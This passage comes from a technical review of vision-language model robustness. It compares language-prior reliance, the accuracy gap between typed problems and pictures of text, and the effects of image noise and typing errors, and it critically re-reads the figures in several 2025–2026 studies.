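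VCD lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's adherence from 42.7% to 39.2%. A bias towards "yes" can't explain this improvement, because the questions are multiple choice. However, the model's prior answer is always wrong on this test, so any method that pushes answers away from the prior will look good. On ordinary photographs, where most bananas are yellow, the same method could cause errors.

Training helped more. For each belief that a model holds with over 90% confidence, Ma and colleagues generated 20 sentences describing real exceptions and trained the model on them without images. Adherence fell to 35.1%, and scores on four general benchmarks changed by less than two points. Another method, which penalizes answers driven by the prior, lowered adherence further, to 32.1%, but cut accuracy on MMMU-Pro from 55.9% to 41.9%.

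### Comparing the model's layers with and without the image

A model's answers alone don't show where in the model the image takes effect. In *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) run a VLM on the same question with and without the image. At each layer $l$ of the language model, they compare the vectors at the last position, from which the model will produce its answer: $z^l_{\text{vis}}$ with the image and $z^l_{\text{blind}}$ without it.

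They split the questions into those whose answer changes when the image is removed and those whose answer stays the same. In the early layers, the distance between the two vectors is similar for both groups. From a certain layer on, it becomes clearly larger for the questions whose answer changes. Long and colleagues call this layer the visual integration point, $l^*$. They found one in all ten VLMs they tested, for example at layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layer 9 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5. Their measure of how much the image affects an answer is the average distance from that layer to the last layer, $L$:

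$$\mathrm{TVI}=\frac{1}{L-l^*+1}\sum_{l=l^*}^{L} d\left(z^l_{\text{vis}},z^l_{\text{blind}}\right).$$

A low total visual integration (TVI) suggests that the model is relying on its language prior. How late the gap between the two groups appears is more informative than the gap itself, which is expected because different answers require different final vectors.

TVI predicts whether answers are correct much better than attention to the image does. On VLind-Bench, which uses images that contradict common knowledge, TVI's rank correlation with correctness was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.09 for attention. Part of TVI's correlation comes from the wording of the questions. Long and colleagues worded every VLind-Bench question so that the correct answer is "yes", as in "Is the Statue of Liberty holding a sword?" Without the image, a model would usually answer "no", so the image has to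 change the model's vectors for it to answer correctly.

Moving the vectors more does not guarantee much better answers. When Long and colleagues increased Qwen2.5-VL's attention to the image, TVI rose from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.3%. They did not test noisy images. Noise could itself move the vectors, as other alterations did in Wani and colleagues' tests, so a high TVI on a noisy image would not prove that the model had read it correctly.

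### Longer reasoning and attention to the image

Long reasoning can make a model rely less on the image. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step raised its adherence on ViSiP-Bench from 42.7% to 47.7% and lowered its accuracy from 51.3% to 43.1%. Ma and colleagues also cite research in which extended reasoning reduced attention to the image and increased hallucination. As a model generates text, that text makes up a growing share of its input, and an early guess based on the prior can become a premise for later steps.

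However, the loss of attention is not inevitable. Kang and colleagues found that attention to the image rises repeatedly during successful chains of reasoning, while in failed chains it more often fades after the opening or returns at the wrong moment. They define a "visual revisit" by comparing the attention $A_t$ that the model pays to the image at word $t$ with its average $\bar A_t$ over the previous 16 words:

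$$z_t=\frac{\max(0,\;A_t-\bar A_t)}{\bar A_t}.$$

If the average is 0.10 and attention jumps to 0.15, then $z_t$ is 0.5. About 55% of the peaks coincided with steps that people had marked as decisions, compared with 17% expected by chance. Low attention between peaks can be harmless, since a line of arithmetic does not require attending to the diagram again. This may be one reason average attention predicts correctness so poorly in Long and colleagues' tests.

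The benefits of reasoning can also outweigh the harm. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B did much better on MMMU-Pro than the direct version, even with distorted images. Reasoning is most likely to do harm when the question is simply what the picture shows.

### Training on misleading text

*PerturboLLaVA* (2025) describes a way to train models to rely on the image rather than on plausible but misleading text. GPT-4o wrote misleading passages for 160,000 of the question-and-answer examples in LLaVA-1.5's training data. For example, a question about a green banana might follow the remark that bananas turn yellow as they ripen. The model still has to give the correct answer, so it learns to check such remarks against the image.

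| Training | Captions with an invented object | Caption length | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.2% | 100 | 67.3 |
| Misleading text, with a warning to ignore it | 36.1% | 89 | 68.9 |
| Misleading text, no warning | 32.3% | 78 | 66.5 |
| Random text, with a warning to ignore it | 52.4% | 99 | 67.4 |

The misleading content matters, because random text barely reduced invented objects. The share of mentioned objects that were invented also fell, from 15.0% to 10.4%, so the whole improvement can't be explained by shorter captions giving the model fewer chances to invent something. Leaving out the warning made the model more cautious and lowered its general score. On HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and misleading questions, random text raised the score from 46.9% to 49.0%, while misleading text with a warning raised it only to 47.5%, so the improvement there may not come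 from resisting plausible falsehoods.

On the same captions, VCD lowered the share with an invented object only slightly, from 54.2% to 51.2%. Yin and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction, possibly because the two studies generated captions differently.

The training images in *PerturboLLaVA* were not degraded. When an image is very noisy, accompanying text, such as a remark about ripe bananas, may be better evidence than the pixels, and a model trained to discount such text could do worse than one that takes it into account. *PerturboLLaVA* does not test this case.

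### Training models to look again

RECAP, Kang and colleagues' training method, encourages models to look back at the image during long reasoning. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, rewards a correct final answer and gives every word of the reasoning the same credit. RECAP instead passes the reward back from the answer towards the start, multiplying it at each step by a factor below 1. The factor is closer to 1 where the model looks back at the image (0.99 rather than 0.9 in one example), so the steps leading up to that point receive more credit. RECAP changes only training, so the finished model takes no longer to run.

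On HallusionBench, RECAP scored 66.6% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 62.8% for GRPO and 60.1% before reinforcement learning. Its lead over GRPO was 3.5 points with InternVL3 and 4.1 with LLaVA-OneVision. RECAP had no lead on questions that need only a short answer, where the model does little reasoning during which it could stop using the image. RECAP can also draw the model's attention to a conspicuous object unrelated to the question, as in about 15% of its remaining errors.

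Kang and colleagues then degraded the images. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on HallusionBench at the strongest setting of each change.

| Image | GRPO | RECAP | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.8% | 66.6% | 3.8 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 53.4% | 58.5% | 5.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 10 | 53.9% | 57.0% | 3.1 |
| 30% of patches replaced with grey | 52.1% | 59.0% | 6.9 |
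| Irrelevant icon in a corner | 58.9% | 63.2% | 4.3 |

RECAP was more accurate than GRPO under every change to the images, but most of its lead already existed on clean images. Gaussian noise lowered RECAP's accuracy by 8.1 points and GRPO's by 9.4, while heavy compression lowered RECAP's slightly more than GRPO's. RECAP's lead was largest when patches were missing. Kang and colleagues call this the hardest case for RECAP and say its lead narrows there, which does not match these figures.

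HallusionBench uses yes/no questions, so the losses are more serious than they look. If guessing scores about 50%, the model trained with GRPO scored only 3.4 points above chance under Gaussian noise, and the one trained with RECAP 8.5 points above. Kang and colleagues don't report how the models score without the image, so part of RECAP's lead could come from better guesses. The lead shrank under JPEG compression, possibly because compression discards fine detail across the whole picture, and returning to the image can help only if the relevant detail has survived.

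## The same problem as typed text and as a picture of text

To compare grounding with reasoning over text alone, researchers can give a model the same problem twice, once typed and once as a picture of the typed words. The problem, the correct answer and the reasoning it takes stay the same, and only the input format differs. The text-image accuracy gap is the accuracy a model loses when it gets the picture:

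$$G=A_{\text{typed}}-A_{\text{picture}}.$$

Adding noise to the picture and measuring $G$ again shows how much of the gap comes from noise.

Comparing typed text with pictures of text requires the same problems in both formats, because unrelated benchmarks differ in more than format. *VisTIRA* (Khaki, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 58.8% of a set of maths problems from typeset pictures, but only 32.5% of a set of homework problems from users' own images. The homework images may be harder to read, but the problems may also be harder to solve, and their answer key came from another AI model, which may have made mistakes. Without typed versions of the homework problems, nobody can tell how much each factor contributes to the gap.

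The design also limits how much the model can rely on its language prior, because the question itself is in the picture. If noise made the question illegible, the model would have almost nothing to guess from, especially on maths problems without answer options.

### Noise adds little to the gap

Khaki and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 maths problems that range from standard exercises to olympiad questions. A language model rewrote each problem in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and software turned the result into a clean picture. For the noisy version, Khaki and colleagues applied random combinations of six changes that imitate photographs of printed or handwritten maths:

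- Gaussian blur
- Gaussian noise
- changes of brightness and contrast
- JPEG compression
- a paper-coloured tint
- slight rotation

| | Typed | Clean picture | Noisy picture | Gap, clean | Gap, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.94% | 73.94% | 72.65% | 6.00 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.19% | 58.77% | 59.26% | 5.42 | 4.93 |

With noise added, GPT-5 solved about 65 fewer of the 5,000 problems (1.3 percentage points), and Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved about 25 more (0.5 points). If noise switched one answer in ten between right and wrong, each change would have a standard error of about 0.45 points, so GPT-5's loss is probably real and Qwen's gain is probably chance. Most of the gap between typed text and pictures of text exists without noise. For GPT-5, the gap with clean images is 82% of the gap with noisy ones.

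Qwen probably stayed stable because the changes were too mild to hide black print on a white page. Black on white has four times the contrast of the faint crossbar in the earlier example, so it stands out from the same noise four times as clearly. Khaki and colleagues instead argue that the model already struggles so much with layout and formulas that noise adds no further errors. But it still solved 59% of the problems from pictures, and it would have lost many of those if noise had made the formulas illegible. Heavier damage to text does matter, as Qwen2.5-VL's large loss on TextVQA in Parikh and colleagues' tests showed.

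The test compares noisy pictures with typed problems that contain no errors. Typing errors could lower the score on typed problems as well.

The figures in Khaki and colleagues' paper don't support their conclusion that smaller models have larger gaps. GPT-5's gap is slightly larger than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's in percentage points. Relative to their accuracy on typed text, GPT-5 loses 7.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses 8.4%. That difference is too small, and between too few models, to establish a trend.

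### Misreading explains little of the gap on clear type

The obvious explanation for the clean gap is that models misread the picture. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, the paper that introduces the TIGER training method, tested this with a third version of each problem. They first asked the model to transcribe the picture, then gave it its own transcription as typed text. This splits the gap in two:

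$$A_{\text{typed}}-A_{\text{picture}}=\underbrace{(A_{\text{typed}}-A_{\text{transcribed}})}_{\text{reading loss}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{transcribed}}-A_{\text{picture}})}_{\text{remaining loss}}.$$

If misreading caused the gap, the transcription would contain the same mistakes, and the model would do no better with the transcription than with the picture. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, with the pictures showing black type on a white background.

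| | Typed | Transcribed | Picture | Reading loss | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 | −2.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.3 | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 | −0.9 | 5.5 |

The models scored 7.2 points lower on average when a problem was given as a picture of text instead of typed text, and almost none of that drop came from misreading. Three of the four models scored slightly higher with their own transcriptions of the pictures than with the original text.

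Lau and colleagues also report that Qwen3-VL-8B had transcribed the problem correctly in 92% of the cases where it gave a wrong answer. This figure is weak evidence about what caused the errors. The model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and got about a quarter of them wrong even when they were typed, so most of its errors would follow a correct transcription anyway. The same data are better used to estimate how much the misread problems lowered the score. The model solved 5 of the 16 problems it misread, compared with 73% of the others. If it had solved those 16 at the same rate as the others, its score would have risen by 1.3 points, out of a gap of nearly 5.

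A correct transcription shows that a model can read the problem when asked to, but the model may still read it less accurately while solving it.

The other evidence on misreading is a correlation. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tested seven VLMs on seven benchmarks and measured the character error rate of their transcriptions. If a transcription of an $N$-character text has $S$ wrong characters, $D$ missing ones and $I$ extra ones, the rate is

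$$\mathrm{CER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

Across pairs of models and benchmarks, the correlation between character error rate and accuracy was only −0.279, so character error rate accounts for about 8% of the variation. But the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, which could hide a stronger link. Character error rate also counts all characters equally. A model that reads $x^2$ as $x^3$ in a 200-character problem has an error rate of 0.5% but will probably get the answer wrong. Sun and colleagues make the same point about operators and variable names. Lau and colleagues' transcription test is stronger evidence, because any misreading that mattered would have carried over into the typed copy.

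Misreading may explain more of the gap in the tests by Khaki and colleagues, who used a separate program, DeepSeek-OCR, to transcribe the pictures. GPT-5 scored 77.5% with only the transcription, which recovers 59% of its gap between picture and text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 58.8% with only the transcription, no better than with the picture, but 63.9% with both, almost as high as with the original text. Perhaps each source made up for errors in the other. In a sample of 300 problems, those that Qwen solved only with the transcription's help averaged 87 tokens, compared with 61 for those it solved either way, which fits the idea that it has trouble reading dense text.

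### Models that skip the working

Sun and colleagues found a much larger effect. Some models reason far less when the problem is a picture. Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters for typed problems and 32 for pictures, and Pixtral-12B's averaged 115 and 23. One problem described a hiker who has covered 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour overall. Qwen3-VL-8B worked out from the typed version that one hour remained for the last 6 miles and answered 6, but its whole response to the picture was "12".

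On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 30.7% when the problems were shown as pictures instead of typed text. It scored 94.8% when it transcribed the pictures first and solved the typed transcriptions in a separate step, so it could read them. InternVL3.5-8B, by contrast, scored 95.3% in both formats, and GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher with pictures.

The instructions probably made the collapse worse. They told models to put "only the final answer" between two tags, which a model could take as a request to leave out the working. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 19.5% on GSM8K even with typed text, although it solved 63.8% of the harder MATH-500 problems when Lau and colleagues tested it. The clearest sign is that Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when the picture contained both the problem and the instructions, but 4.5% when the instructions were typed instead. The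 problem was in the picture both times, so poor reading can't explain the difference.

Sun and colleagues sorted 4,195 errors into categories. Calculation errors rose from 11.1% of errors on typed problems to 16.7% on pictures, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. They infer that pictures leave a model's knowledge and logic intact and only suppress the working that would catch arithmetic slips. But some models made many more errors on pictures, and a constant share of a larger total means more reasoning errors. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that their annotators disagreed most about how to distinguish factual errors from reasoning errors.

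A training experiment gives better support. Sun and colleagues took each model's correct solutions to typed problems and trained the model to write the same solutions when shown pictures of those problems. With about 7,000 examples from GSM8K's training set, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on pictures rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, within 1.4 points of its typed score. The image encoder was frozen, so the improvement came from the language model learning to use the encoder's output. By the data-processing inequality, that output must already have contained the text of nearly all the problems.

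Training on one kind of question also helped with others. After InternVL3-8B was trained on GSM8K, its accuracy on pictures of MMLU questions, which test knowledge of 57 subjects, rose from 33.9% to 68.0%. That makes it unlikely that the models had simply learned more arithmetic.

### Small print and handwriting

Misreading matters more when the type is hard to read. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared about 30 VLMs on 1,500 questions, nearly all multiple choice, presented both as typed text and as images of text. For 1,000 of the questions, the model also gets the photograph, diagram or other picture that the question is about. The image of the question is separate, so it doesn't cover any of that picture.

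The gap varied enormously:

| Model | Typed | Picture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9% | 61.6% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 80.3% | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 67.2% | 64.1% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.1% | 52.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | 11.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.5% | 28.0% | 25.5 |

Much of the benchmark uses hard-to-read type. About 37% of the questions are in 9-point type, and 32% are in Brush Script, which imitates handwriting. At the resolution Liu and colleagues chose, a point is one pixel, so the lowercase letters of 9-point Arial are about 5 pixels high. Tang and Shin found that most models stop reading clean eye charts reliably at roughly that height.

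Large, clean type nearly closed the gap between typed text and pictures of text for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, and in some settings the model did slightly better with the picture. The gap was 7.7 points with 9-point type and 9.2 with Brush Script. In preliminary tests on other benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B also improved as the type grew to between 32 and 48 points, but they stayed below their typed scores even at the best size. Sun and colleagues also found that changing the font moved accuracy by up to 47 points, with handwriting the most harmful, and that most models' accuracy fell sharply once the resolution dropped below half.

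To see how much of the gap comes from recognizing the letters, Liu and colleagues had separate programs transcribe the pictures. With transcriptions from the best one, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, Qwen3-VL-8B recovered 3.7 of its 6.8 lost points and InternVL3.5-8B recovered 6.7 of its 9.1. The remaining 2 to 3 points must come from differences between the transcription and the original, such as a wrong letter or a lost line break, or from chance, because the model receives both versions as typed text. Liu and colleagues instead argue that these points show a difference between typed text and pictures beyond recognition.

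Pictures of real documents seem to reverse the gap in one of Sun and colleagues' tests. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% with images of the pages and 51.9% with typed text. Sun and colleagues suggest that models do better with real documents because those documents resemble the training data. That can explain only part of the advantage, because the model still scored about 70% with plain images of the same text. Something probably also lowered the typed-text score, for which the model received an entire paper as one long text. On Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.2 did better with typed text, scoring 97.5% compared with 71.7% for screenshots.

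### What separates the explanations

The three explanations are that models misread pictures, that they skip the intermediate steps, and that they fail to apply their reasoning to what they have read. Lau and colleagues favour the last, which they call a reasoning-access gap. The conflict is smaller than it looks because the tests differ in legibility, instructions and type of question. Results for a single model, Qwen3-VL-8B, show how much these differences matter.

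| Questions | Type | Typed | Picture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, "only the final answer" | clear | 93.6% | 30.7% | 62.9 |
| MATH-500, with reasoning | clear | 75.5% | 70.9% | 4.7 |
| MMLU | clear | 78.4% | 71.0% | 7.4 |
| VISTA-Bench, questions from MMLU | often small or handwritten | 68.4% | 58.2% | 10.2 |

The gap between typed text and pictures of text is 13 times as large on GSM8K as on MATH-500, even though GSM8K is easier. Skipped working explains this well, because it makes a model fail exactly the problems it reliably solves when it writes out the steps. It doesn't explain the gap on MATH-500, and Lau and colleagues ruled out answer length as an explanation for that gap.

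Legibility explains much of the rest. GPT-5.2 lost only 1.4 points on MMLU when Sun and colleagues rendered the questions in clear type, but 13.0 points on the MMLU questions in VISTA-Bench. VISTA-Bench uses only a selection of MMLU questions, so the two sets differ, but its small print and Brush Script are the most likely reason for such a large difference.

Even when the type is clear and the model does reason, it still loses several points on pictures of text. "Reasoning access" is mainly a name for this remaining loss, but Lau and colleagues have some direct evidence for it. Their method, TIGER, collects problems that a model solves as typed text but fails as pictures, then uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to the pictures. After training Qwen3-VL-8B this way, they inserted the internal vectors it produced for each picture into the untrained model. The untrained model's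 accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 70.9% to 75.2%, about its score on typed text. So the untrained model could reason well enough, but had trouble with how its own image vectors represented the problem.

The gains from the training are harder to interpret. TIGER raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on pictures of MATH-500 problems by 11.5 points, but training on typed versions of the same problems raised it by 8.4, so most of the gain came from practice at maths. The pictures mattered much more for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which gained 18.9 points from TIGER and 6.0 from typed training. TIGER also improved Qwen3-VL-8B's results on real diagrams and charts. The model gained 11.3 points on MathVerse, a set of problems with geometric diagrams, but only 0.9 on a set of questions about complex charts.

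Newer models still differ in accuracy between typed text and pictures of text. The table gives Lau and colleagues' results for three of them, with accuracy on typed text before the arrow and on pictures after it. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7% → 94.0% | 76.1% → 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% → 94.2% | 73.9% → 65.6% |
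| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9% → 93.8% | 82.0% → 77.8% |

The average gap is 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on GPQA Diamond. The MATH-500 gap looks small because the models score close to the maximum, but the number of wrong answers nearly doubled for the Gemma and Qwen models. On GPQA Diamond, Gemini's gap is about eight questions, so chance could explain much of it, but the other two gaps are probably real. Chemical formulas and other notation may also make these questions harder to read than school maths.

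### Looking instead of reading

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found that more reasoning does not fix most visual errors, which suggests that skipped working is not the main problem with images in general. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, some with images and some without. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on these errors than on text and symbolic tasks.

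The 73% depends partly on how many of the questions test perception, and on how Kelly and colleagues chose them. They built each set of four related questions from one that at least one of five recent models had got wrong. The finding about reasoning is more informative. A model that has read a word problem correctly can catch an arithmetic error by writing out the steps. If it has miscounted the mugs, its written reasoning starts from the wrong number, and more steps won't correct that unless they include checking the image again.

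Recognizing a mug in a photograph is also a different task from reading rendered text, and results for one don't carry over to the other. A picture of text has an exact typed equivalent, so the comparison is fair. The same comparison doesn't work for a photograph, because any description leaves something out and the person writing it has already done the recognizing. The text-image accuracy gap therefore measures how well a model reads and uses words in a picture, not whether it recognizes a scene. Even models that read large type almost perfectly may have trouble with scenes that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in current models on 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily and that are hard to guess from the text.

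## Noise in the words compared with noise in the image

Typed text can be noisy too, and tests of language models show that a few wrong letters can cost them a lot of accuracy.

### Typing errors in reasoning problems

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, altered the wording of four sets of problems: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical common sense), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text) and GSM8K (school word problems). They compared three kinds of change. A keyboard error replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, as in "expkains". A swap reverses two adjacent letters, as in "meltde". Filler adds expressions such as "um" but leaves the original words intact.

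The table gives per cent accuracy on GSM8K when 10% of the words contained one letter error each.

| Model | Clean | Filler | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 84.0 | 70.6 | 56.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 80.2 | 72.9 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 | 70.9 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7 | 37.8 | 27.6 | 20.1 |

Filler hardly affected accuracy, while swaps lowered it by 20 to 28 points for each model. With errors in 30% of the words, average accuracy over the four benchmarks fell from 74% to below 40%. At that error rate, all four models scored close to chance on PIQA, which has two options per question.

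Misspellings are harmful partly because of how language models divide text into tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, but a misspelling usually splits it into several unusual fragments, which then receive a disproportionate share of the model's attention. Zhu and colleagues ran models on misspelled GSM8K problems and substituted the attention pattern from the correct version, the embeddings of the correct tokens, or both. Substituting both recovered 45–71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four models. Substituting only the attention pattern lowered accuracy further, because the model then attended to the right positions while they still held the wrong tokens.

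Some errors also change the problem. Swapping two digits turns 15 into 51, and no reader could tell that the writer meant 15. When a swap hit a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it didn't. The 77% includes many cases in which even a perfect reasoner would have given the "wrong" answer. The 33% is better evidence of a weakness in the models, since a person could probably work out most of the misspelled words from context.

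Reasoning at length did not protect OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The table shows its average accuracy on the four benchmarks, again with errors in 10% of the words.

| | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without thinking | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

Keyboard errors lowered the thinking version's score by 14.7 points, 1.6 times the drop for the same model without thinking. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an early misreading affects more steps in a long chain of reasoning. But each version answered only 400 questions, so the difference between the two drops is only about twice its standard error of roughly 3 points. The pattern was different for the older GPT-4o on GSM8K, where step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 42% to 90% on clean problems and from 40% to 70% on problems with swapped letters. Reasoning increased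 the loss from swapped letters, but the model was still far more accurate with reasoning than without it, much as Qwen3-VL-8B was on distorted images.

### Do typing errors harm reasoning most?

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with numbers by leaving digits and number words unchanged. Their program, MulTypo, imitates typing errors on each language's keyboard. They tested 18 open models in 12 languages, with errors in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words.

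They conclude that typing errors harm reasoning more than classification. The Qwen models' average score on MGSM, a multilingual set of maths word problems, fell from around 40% on clean text to around 27% at the highest error rate. Errors in 10% of the words hardly changed their score on XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

The conclusion depends on how one measures the loss, because guessing gets a third of the questions right on XNLI but almost none on MGSM. The table compares Gemma 3 4B's results across the tasks, averaged over the languages tested. Belebele tests reading comprehension, and MMMLU tests general knowledge.

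| Task | Chance level | Errors in 10% of words | Errors in 70% of words | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 33% | 55.8% | 43.2% | 12.6 | 56% |
| Belebele | 25% | 76.6% | 61.9% | 14.7 | 29% |
| MMMLU | 25% | 43.4% | 31.3% | 12.2 | 66% |
| MGSM | 0% | 53.8% | 38.8% | 15.0 | 28% |

The model loses the most points on MGSM, but the smallest share of its above-chance accuracy. This model, at least, shows no clear sign that reasoning is especially fragile when the numbers are protected from noise.

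A cruder error generator that ignored the keyboard layout lowered the same model's MGSM score to 12.0% at the highest rate, compared with 38.8% for MulTypo. On XNLI, the two generators differed by only 2.5 points. The cruder errors may also have changed numbers, which would explain why they lowered the maths score so much more.

### Changing the image, the question or both

Studies that disturb both the image and the text given to the same model at least avoid differences between models. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested changes so mild that they hardly count as noise. Each image had 27 variants, made for example by shifting it a few pixels, cropping its edges or rotating it slightly, and a language model rephrased each question in ten ways. On NaturalBench, a set of questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept the same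 answer under every image change on 71% of the questions and under every rephrasing on 67%.

Despite these similar shares, the model may not be equally stable on both sides, because it had 27 chances to change its answer on the image side and only ten on the text side. 55% of the questions were stable under both kinds of noise, compared with about 48% expected if the two kinds of stability were unrelated. Most of this link disappears once the model's confidence is taken into account. When its confidence is low, a small change to either input can change its answer.

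Rosenfeld and colleagues changed one input at a time. The TrustGen benchmark, from *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), also changes both at once. It randomly assigned 400 questions about images to three groups, with changes to the image, the question or both. Ten VLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept between 82% and 97.5% of their answers overall. Changing only the image had little effect, and changing both inputs had the largest.

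The larger effect of joint changes does not show that the two kinds of noise make each other worse, because independent effects would also add up. If image changes alone altered 4% of answers and text changes alone altered 8%, independent effects would together alter about 12%. Each group also had only about 133 questions, and the questions differed between groups. TrustGen excluded text changes that altered a question's meaning but kept mirrored and upside-down images, which can change the correct answer. It also scores consistency rather than accuracy, so it would count a model like BLIP-2 as robust because its answers hardly changed under noise, even though most were wrong.

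Latif and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers*, measured accuracy instead. They combined 18 image corruptions with 18 text corruptions, from synonyms to spellings such as "b1ue lego fi9ures". They then tried to repair the image with trained denoising networks, the question with a prompted language model, or both. Repairing only the question worked best for three of the five VLMs, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, and repairing both worked best for the other two.

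The study concludes that VLMs rely too much on text, but repairing the text may have helped more than repairing the images simply because the text repair worked better. In the published examples, the language model restored nearly every corrupted question exactly or almost exactly. The image denoisers left visible damage, especially after elastic distortion, and sometimes lowered accuracy. A model also needs the question to determine what to look for in the image, so some dependence on text is unavoidable.

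Misleading text can do more harm than misspelled text. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) combined blurred images with retrieved documents that pointed to wrong answers. Four VLMs that scored 92.5–94.2% on clean inputs fell to 41.3–59.9% under these conditions. But a misleading document is false evidence rather than noise, so these losses partly measure how much the models rely on retrieved text.

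### Small edits to CLIP's text

Noise in the text can also cause an image-text match to fail. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) used seven CLIP-type models to rank about a million video frames by how well they matched each of 190 search queries. They then edited the queries and compared the new rankings with the originals. Their measure of instability, which gives more weight to the top results, is 0 when the two rankings are identical and approaches 1 when they have nothing in common.

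Paraphrases, synonyms and cutting a query down to keywords changed the rankings most. Typing errors and changes of punctuation did less, but even adding a full stop at the end of a query changed which frames came out on top. Tran and Rossetto call a model brittle if a small movement of the text embedding causes a large change in the ranking:

$$\text{brittleness}=\log\left(\frac{\text{instability}\times d_{\text{between}}}{d_{\text{edit}}}\right).$$

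Here $d_{\text{edit}}$ is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the original and edited query, and $d_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance between different queries. By this measure, the models overreacted most to trivial edits such as changes to punctuation and capitalization.

Part of this result may come from the formula, which divides instability by cosine distance. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle between two vectors. Suppose one edit turns the query's vector by 0.1 radians and another by 0.2, and the ranking changes in proportion to the angle, with instabilities of 0.2 and 0.4. The distances are about 0.005 and 0.02, so the ratio is 40 for the smaller edit and 20 for the larger. The model looks twice as brittle under the smaller edit, even though the ranking changed by the same amount per radian in both cases.

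A changed ranking isn't necessarily worse, since many frames may fit a query about equally well. The results don't carry over to VLMs such as LLaVA, which don't use CLIP's text encoder, but they do show that noise in the text can disturb the match while the image stays the same. The most stable models included one trained on misspelled text and one that uses a large language model as its text encoder, so sensitivity to text noise depends partly on training and design.

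### Why the numbers can't be compared directly

Whether models seem to handle noise better in images or in text depends on which results are compared. GPT-5's score fell by only 1.3 points on noisy pictures of maths problems in Khaki and colleagues' test, while swapped letters lowered GPT-5.4 Thinking's score on GSM8K by 23 points. This pair suggests that models handle image noise far better. However, heavy image noise lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score on TextVQA by nearly 48 points, while filler words barely lowered language models' scores, which suggests the opposite.

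The two kinds of noise remove different amounts of information, so neither conclusion follows. A typing error destroys the intended character. If someone hits "k" instead of "l", the computer stores a perfect "k", and only the context can suggest what the writer meant. Mild pixel noise changes every pixel in a picture of text but usually leaves every letter legible. With black print on white and noise of standard deviation 0.1, even a four-pixel detail stands out from the noise by a factor of 20, so a good reader would lose nothing. Heavy blur, however, can erase whole words that a typing error would only misspell.

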